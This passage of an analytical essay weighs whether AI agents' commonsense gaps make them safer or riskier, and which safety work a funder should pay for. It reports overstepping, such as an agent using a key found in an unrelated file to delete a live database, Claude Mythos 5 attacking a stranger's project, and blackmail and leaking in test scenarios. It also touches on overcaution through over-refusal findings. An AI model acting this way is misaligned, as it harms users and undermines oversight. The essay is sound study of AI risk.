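Strategic awareness is much narrower than common sense. An agent could know how people would respond to an attempted takeover without knowing what happens to an egg in a high-speed oven. A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's framework should therefore focus on mistakes about people and power, and largely ignore those about everyday matters such as groceries. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the rest of the argument as the claim that some of these systems will seek power because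 their goals are wrong, and that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity. The argument covers only deliberate harm, so evidence that agents cause accidents neither supports nor weakens it.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about this risk. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI to spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with each other. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

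| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the debate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (after the debate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The third row shows that both groups expected machines to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century, so the sceptics weren't simply unimpressed by AI. Some sceptics expected a "long tail" of tasks that would still need people, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage. But the groups also disagreed about three things that watching an agent run a café couldn't settle: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone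 would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants which events before 2030 would change their minds. Progress in many AI capabilities would matter little. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown, but even the answer to a top question would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them. The 2026 attack on a stranger's software project is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although the model was trying to finish an exercise, not to gain power.

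The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions from that earlier tournament, so we can't use their track records to decide which group to believe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, put more weight on how people adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and take care where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue that a system that interpreted instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail at minor tasks long before anyone gave it major ones.

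Narayanan and Kapoor's argument answers the story about the flooded dam better than Pinker's claim that the story refutes itself, because it doesn't require the machine to be wise. People only have to notice the machine's mistakes and refuse to give it more responsibility. Hospitals and airlines may well do that. But Jer Crane unknowingly gave PocketOS's agent access to his live database, and Summer Yue gave hers more responsibility after weeks of good behaviour on a small inbox. Muse also spread within weeks rather than decades. The argument may hold for power stations but fail for everything that people can connect to an agent with a few clicks.

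In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The causes they named most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks.

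They thought a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity was far less likely, and that its probability depended on how fast AI improves:

| Median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is just a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks and would presumably have few commonsense deficits. These experts associate greater competence with about five times the risk over the longer periods. This partly supports the view that incompetence is protective, but the forecasters explained the higher risk by saying that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, so an AI that gained common sense slowly might not carry the same risk.

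Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got much more alarming numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which they asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

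If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

The risks overlap heavily, so nobody should combine them this way. "Catastrophic" covered $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democratic norms as well as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas FRI reported medians. Their category of dangerous capabilities includes harm from criminals, from systems with bad goals and from plain malfunction, so a forecaster interested in common sense can't tell from the 21.5% which of these the experts feared.

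### A model of the disagreement

A simple model shows how people who agree about current AI agents can still disagree about future ones. Its numbers are invented and don't estimate any real risk.

Let *u* be how well agents understand the everyday world, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as well as a sensible adult). Suppose that people trust agents with a share *u* of the consequential work, because trust grows as errors fall, and that agents get a share 1 − *u* of that work wrong. Then:

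accidents = u(1 − u)

Accidents are most common when agents have a middling understanding of the world. They are rare when agents understand almost nothing, because nobody gives those agents important work, and also rare when agents understand nearly everything.

Deliberate harm requires an agent to get several things right in a row. If there are four of them and it manages each with probability *u*, then:

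deliberate harm = m·u⁴

Here *m* is how much deliberate harm agents would do if they understood everything. It depends on their goals and on how well people could stop them.

| Understanding | Accidents | Total risk if m = 0.3 | Total risk if m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The two columns are the same at low understanding, so two people could study such agents for years without discovering that they disagree about *m*. Both would see risk rise as understanding went from poor to middling. After that, one would expect risk to keep rising slightly and the other would expect it to fall by half. In this model, raising understanding from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces total risk only if *m* is below about 0.27.

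Accidents also depend on how quickly people come to trust agents. If trust grows quickly and people hand over a share √u of the work, accidents peak at 0.38, when understanding is only a third of the way up. If people are cautious and hand over u², accidents peak at 0.15, when understanding is two-thirds of the way up. Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect predicting the cautious case, at least for work where mistakes are serious.

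The model counts an accident and a deliberate harm as equally bad, which is a large assumption. If deliberate harm is 100 times worse on average, then even with *m* at 0.05, total harm goes from 0.17 to 0.56 to 3.37 as understanding rises through the three levels in the table. Someone who mainly fears extinction and someone who mainly fears lost data could therefore accept every number in the model and still want opposite things from developers.

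The model also leaves out misuse. A criminal can supply the understanding that an agent lacks, so he could use agents to do serious harm even at 0.2, where the formula gives almost no deliberate harm. The model also leaves out failures that many agents share, because the formula gives only the average number of accidents, not how many happen at once.

Finally, *m* probably won't stay fixed as understanding grows. Developers may train agents to have better goals, as Anthropic seems to have done to some extent after Mythos 5, or agents may get better at hiding bad ones. A single number for understanding is also too simple for an agent that knows a lot about computers and very little about people.

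## Whether safety work should improve, withhold or work around common sense

A funder who wants safer agents could support work to give them more common sense, keep certain knowledge from them, or limit the damage they can do regardless of what they know. More common sense should prevent accidents, but it could also help an agent pursue bad goals, so it isn't obvious which work to fund.

### Giving agents more common sense

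Yejin Choi has long wanted researchers to teach AI more about everyday life. She argued in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (2022) that AI is brittle because it lacks the background knowledge people use to work out what is happening and what will probably happen next.

Common sense matters for safety because good behaviour doesn't fit into a short list of rules. Helping a friend is usually good, but not when it means spreading fake news, and an AI needs to know a lot about people to tell the difference. Choi's team trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Human reviewers accepted 80% to 92% of Delphi's judgements, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a language model without this training. Choi concluded that size alone doesn't give language models human values.

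In the conference talk *Common Sense*, Choi (2023) said that the largest models still made nonsensical errors, and that smaller academic models could sometimes beat them if researchers added knowledge or better reasoning methods. That same year, three years after GPT-3, Barnett was already pointing out that GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers about whether an outcome was good. Choi may well be right that size wasn't enough, but a company paid for whatever else GPT-4 needed.

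LeCun wants AI to learn a *world model*, which predicts what would happen after each possible action. An agent would use these predictions to choose an action that met its goal without breaking a guardrail. With a good enough model, it would foresee the exploding eggs before it suggested the oven. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, works on a design called JEPA, which predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of every detail of a scene.

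World models are a popular research programme that doesn't yet work reliably. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that language models are a dead end. His colleague Pascale Fung argued the same month that AI can't move into the real world without world models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes world models as the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limits in language models. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current world models are still brittle.

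Even a reliable world model might not prevent some of the worst behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 could say that its attack would harm a real person, and it attacked anyway. LeCun's guardrails are supposed to prevent such attacks, but somebody has to define "harm" in a form the machine can check against its predictions.

There are three objections to spending a safety budget on common sense in general. First, developers will pay for it anyway, because an agent that orders useless eggs is a bad product, and another $1 million would add only about 0.1% to what AMI Labs has raised. Second, common sense makes an agent better at nearly everything, including harmful plans. Third, people give agents more to do once the agents stop making silly mistakes.

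### How far safety scores follow ability

The objection about general ability is partly testable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on AI safety tests correlate with scores on tests of general ability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that best captured the differences between models. This sum was each model's ability score, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Finally, they checked whether the models that ranked high on ability also ranked high on each safety test.

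They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then, when there are no ties:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. If the safety ranking were reversed to 4, 3, 2, 1, the correlation would be −100%.

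In the table, a higher test score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that abler models did worse.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises what people consider right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists tricks people have written to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
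| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids unethical acts in text adventure games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with a biological attack | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked ability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they didn't behave more ethically in the games and were more inclined to flatter users.

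Four of the 12 ability tests (PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA) test common sense, so researchers who raised those scores would raise the ability score itself. This follows from Ren and colleagues' choice to count common sense as ability, which is reasonable because scores on the ability tests are closely correlated. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, rather than those that bigger models will probably solve.

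Later studies mostly support this. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among leading models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 tests on 53 models for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability, whether positively or negatively, than with each other.

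In one of their examples, from a test of bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is then asked who is strong. The right reply is that the question can't be answered. A model that says "John" may be biased or may reason badly, so a model that reasons better gets a better score for fairness. Desai and colleagues also found that tests meant to measure different things could agree because they used the same scoring method. A low correlation with ability therefore doesn't prove that a test measures safety.

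*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two tests of academic knowledge with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher scores were better at retail customer service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and restraint). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers included more models. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their scores were similar. This suggests that developers' choices may matter, although the study can't show what caused the differences.

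### Which parts of common sense need separate work

A defender of commonsense research can reply that a funder needn't pay for all of it. Foreseeing harm and knowing when to ask might improve more slowly than other commonsense skills, and developers may neglect these two because they usually reward agents for finishing tasks.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which reviews research on agents' failures, gives some support for this. It treats acting on unwarranted assumptions as largely separate from skill with tools, and reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than a general increase in ability would predict.

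But the ability to foresee harm may be tied to general ability. In R-Judge, one of the tests Wang and colleagues used, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each is unsafe. Accuracy on this test correlated with general knowledge at 0.71. If that holds for agents about to act, developers will make agents better at foreseeing harm simply by building better models.

Knowing when to ask looks more promising, because it depends on *calibration*, or knowing how likely you are to be wrong. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 20.1% between calibration and accuracy in chat models. Chat models were also less well calibrated than the base models they are built from.

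The result depends on how researchers measure calibration. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between a forecast and what happens, and a lower score is better. Suppose one forecaster is always 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% sure and is right 60% of the time. Both know their limits perfectly, but their average scores are:

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

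0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A forecaster can get a better Brier score than another just by knowing more about the weather. Consistent with this, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in Ren's study. A developer could therefore use better Brier scores to claim that its models had become better calibrated when they had only become more accurate.

The low correlation comes from multiple-choice questions and models that are now more than two years old, so it doesn't show how well a present-day agent can judge whether it is about to delete the wrong folder. But it suggests that the next model won't necessarily have this ability, which makes working on it a better use of a safety budget than working on common sense in general.

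*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found a similar gap between knowledge and honesty. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but were no more reliably honest under pressure. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases.

### Building systems that don't model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant and Kumar (2019) wanted more research on advanced AI that doesn't model people. They use "human model" for a representation of what people approve of, how they think or how they behave. Leaving such models out would mean withholding much of the common sense about people and purposes.

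Garrabrant and Kumar worry mainly that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI has a model of humans. If a system that knows nothing about people designs a city's transit network, and the design looks good to the people inspecting it, it probably is good. But a system that has learned what people approve of may produce a design that inspectors like and that fails passengers. Garrabrant and Kumar compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

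Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the designs are good and the inspectors approve all of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad designs, the chance that an approved design is good is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

If the system knows how to please them and they approve 60% of the bad designs, the chance drops to:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

Garrabrant and Kumar also worry about ordinary programming mistakes. A bug that made a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal would be much worse if that goal concerned human welfare than if it concerned puzzles. A system that understands human psychology could also more easily manipulate people or hide what it was doing.

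Leaving out human models has a serious drawback, as proponents of the approach acknowledge. People usually omit some of what they care about when they define a task, and a system that can't model people can't fill the gaps. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that an agent has to understand its user's intentions to tell a brilliant solution from a degenerate one. AlphaGo once turned a game of Go in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended. Other programs have won in equally surprising ways by exploiting bugs in a simulation. Recognizing that only the first kind of solution is welcome requires knowing what the task is for.

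An agent without models of humans would probably cause more accidents in an ordinary home or office, because it would have no way to infer, for example, that a family wants to keep its photographs. Withholding these models suits tasks that people can specify completely and check independently, such as proving a theorem.

Withholding knowledge about people would also require developers to build a different kind of agent. Garrabrant and Kumar thought an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human writing and video. Today's agents are built on language models, which learn from human writing.

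### Filtering hazardous facts out of training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried withholding something much narrower than common sense. They wanted language models that had never learned certain facts about biology that could be relevant to making a weapon but were otherwise normal.

Their software first searched the training text for a list of suspicious terms. In one version, a small AI model then decided whether to remove each document that contained at least two of them. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version removed every such document, or 8.42% of the main training text. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

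On one test of the hazardous knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtering was still effective after 10,000 training steps, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps. Filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities, including performance on PIQA and HellaSwag, two of the commonsense tests in Ren's study.

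The filtered models could still use hazardous information that was given to them. They did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so an agent with a search engine might look up what it had never learned. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, helped by disrupting the model's processing of hazardous material. But every defence failed against an attack that combined extra training with supplied passages.

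Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models didn't consistently become harder to corrupt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

If they are right, nobody could filter out common sense, because it is in almost everything people write. Filtering out knowledge of dangerous biology would mainly protect against misuse and wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a database. This filtering also shouldn't cause many accidents, since few people need their agents to know about dangerous biology. Researchers who study dangerous diseases would lose some useful help, although O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could let trusted users' models look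 up the missing knowledge in a separate database.

### Limiting the damage an agent can do

A third approach is to assume that agents will make mistakes and limit the harm. A key with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have protected PocketOS's database, and both precautions work even if the agent doesn't understand what it is doing.

Telling agents to be careful seems much less effective. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews tests in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. In several of the tests it covers, written safety instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10%.

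Limits on permissions make agents less useful, though, and people who tire of granting permissions one at a time may grant all of them. Undoing an action works only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it cannot reverse a death.

An agent could also hand a decision to a person when it reaches the limits of its competence, as Bundy wanted. A simple rule is to ask whenever:

chance of a mistake × damage from the mistake > cost of asking

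Suppose there is a 1% chance that a folder contains a family's only copies of its photographs, which it values at $5,000. The expected loss from deleting the folder is $50. If asking would take $2 worth of the family's time, the agent should ask. But this rule depends on the agent's calibration. An overconfident agent that puts the chance at one in 10,000 will calculate an expected loss of 50 cents and delete the folder without asking.

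The agent also has to estimate how much damage an action would do, and the agents in Zhang's study overstepped about as often when it would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't. Software could help by marking certain commands as irreversible and requiring approval for them, so that the agent wouldn't have to recognise the danger on its own.

Training agents to be cautious can go too far. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If an agent asks about everything, its user will soon click "yes" without reading. Tests can also reward this kind of caution by accident. On R-Judge's main measure, a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 out of 1, better than five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested. A useful test of when agents hand decisions to users has to penalise needless questions as well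 as failures to ask.

### Fewer errors or more reversible ones

The invented figures for accident volume gave one serious accident a day. If better common sense halved the error rate, there would be one every two days. If companies instead left the error rate the same but made nine in ten of the irreversible actions reversible, there would be one every ten days.

An undo button prevents 90% of serious accidents, while halving errors prevents 50%. Doing both would leave one serious accident every 20 days. Developers would have to cut errors by 90% to prevent as many accidents as the undo button does alone.

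This counts all serious accidents equally, and the ones easiest to undo may be the least serious. Suppose that out of every ten such accidents, nine cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 million. Making the nine cheaper ones undoable would reduce the total cost from $1.09 million to $1 million, or by about 8%. Halving errors of every kind would reduce it by 50%. So an undo button for files is a good way to prevent many small disasters but may do little about a rare large one.

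Neither figure covers deliberate harm, because the calculation assumes that an agent doesn't choose whether its errors are reversible. An agent that wanted to do lasting damage could choose irreversible actions, or wait until it was too late to undo them. A lower error rate might help it carry out its plan. Narrow permissions would still offer some protection if the agent couldn't get around them, but PocketOS's agent found a powerful key in an unrelated file without any apparent wish to do harm. To reduce the risk of deliberate harm, a funder would also have to pay for work on agents' goals, as Hägele and colleagues recommend.

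### Tests for a funder

A funder could begin by estimating which harms a project would reduce, and by how much. Filtering hazardous facts might make a biological attack less likely while leaving everyday accidents unchanged. A delay before deletion might prevent some of those accidents without affecting the risk of an attack.

*Neglect* matters because a funder gets credit only for what wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose a grant helps developers halve the error rate a month earlier than they otherwise would. Starting from one serious accident a day, it prevents:

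0.5 × 30 = 15 accidents

Suppose another grant pays for undo systems that companies wouldn't have built for two years. It prevents:

0.9 × 730 = 657 accidents

The second grant does over 40 times as much good in this example, mostly because nobody else was going to pay for the work. But a funder can't always assume that nobody else will pay for undo systems. Hosting companies have commercial reasons to build them, and Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, added a delay after the accident. A grant might do more good if it funded undo systems for small firms, or for actions that pass through several companies' systems, where no single company is responsible for reversing them.

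The remaining test is whether a training method improves safety more than its capability gain would predict. Suppose that, across existing models, every extra ten points of ability come with five more points on a test of asking at the right time. A method that adds ten points of ability and five points of asking only matches the trend. If a method adds two points of ability, the trend predicts one more point of asking, so a gain of 15 points is far better than expected.

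A trend across models is reliable only if it comes from enough of them. When Wang and colleagues had results from seven models, those that more often recognised harmless records as harmless seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, so a funder who had acted on the first result would probably have spent money on solving a trade-off that didn't exist.

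A project can pass all three tests and still change how people use agents. An undo button doesn't make a model more capable, but it makes people more willing to rely on the model, and the extra use could cancel the benefit.
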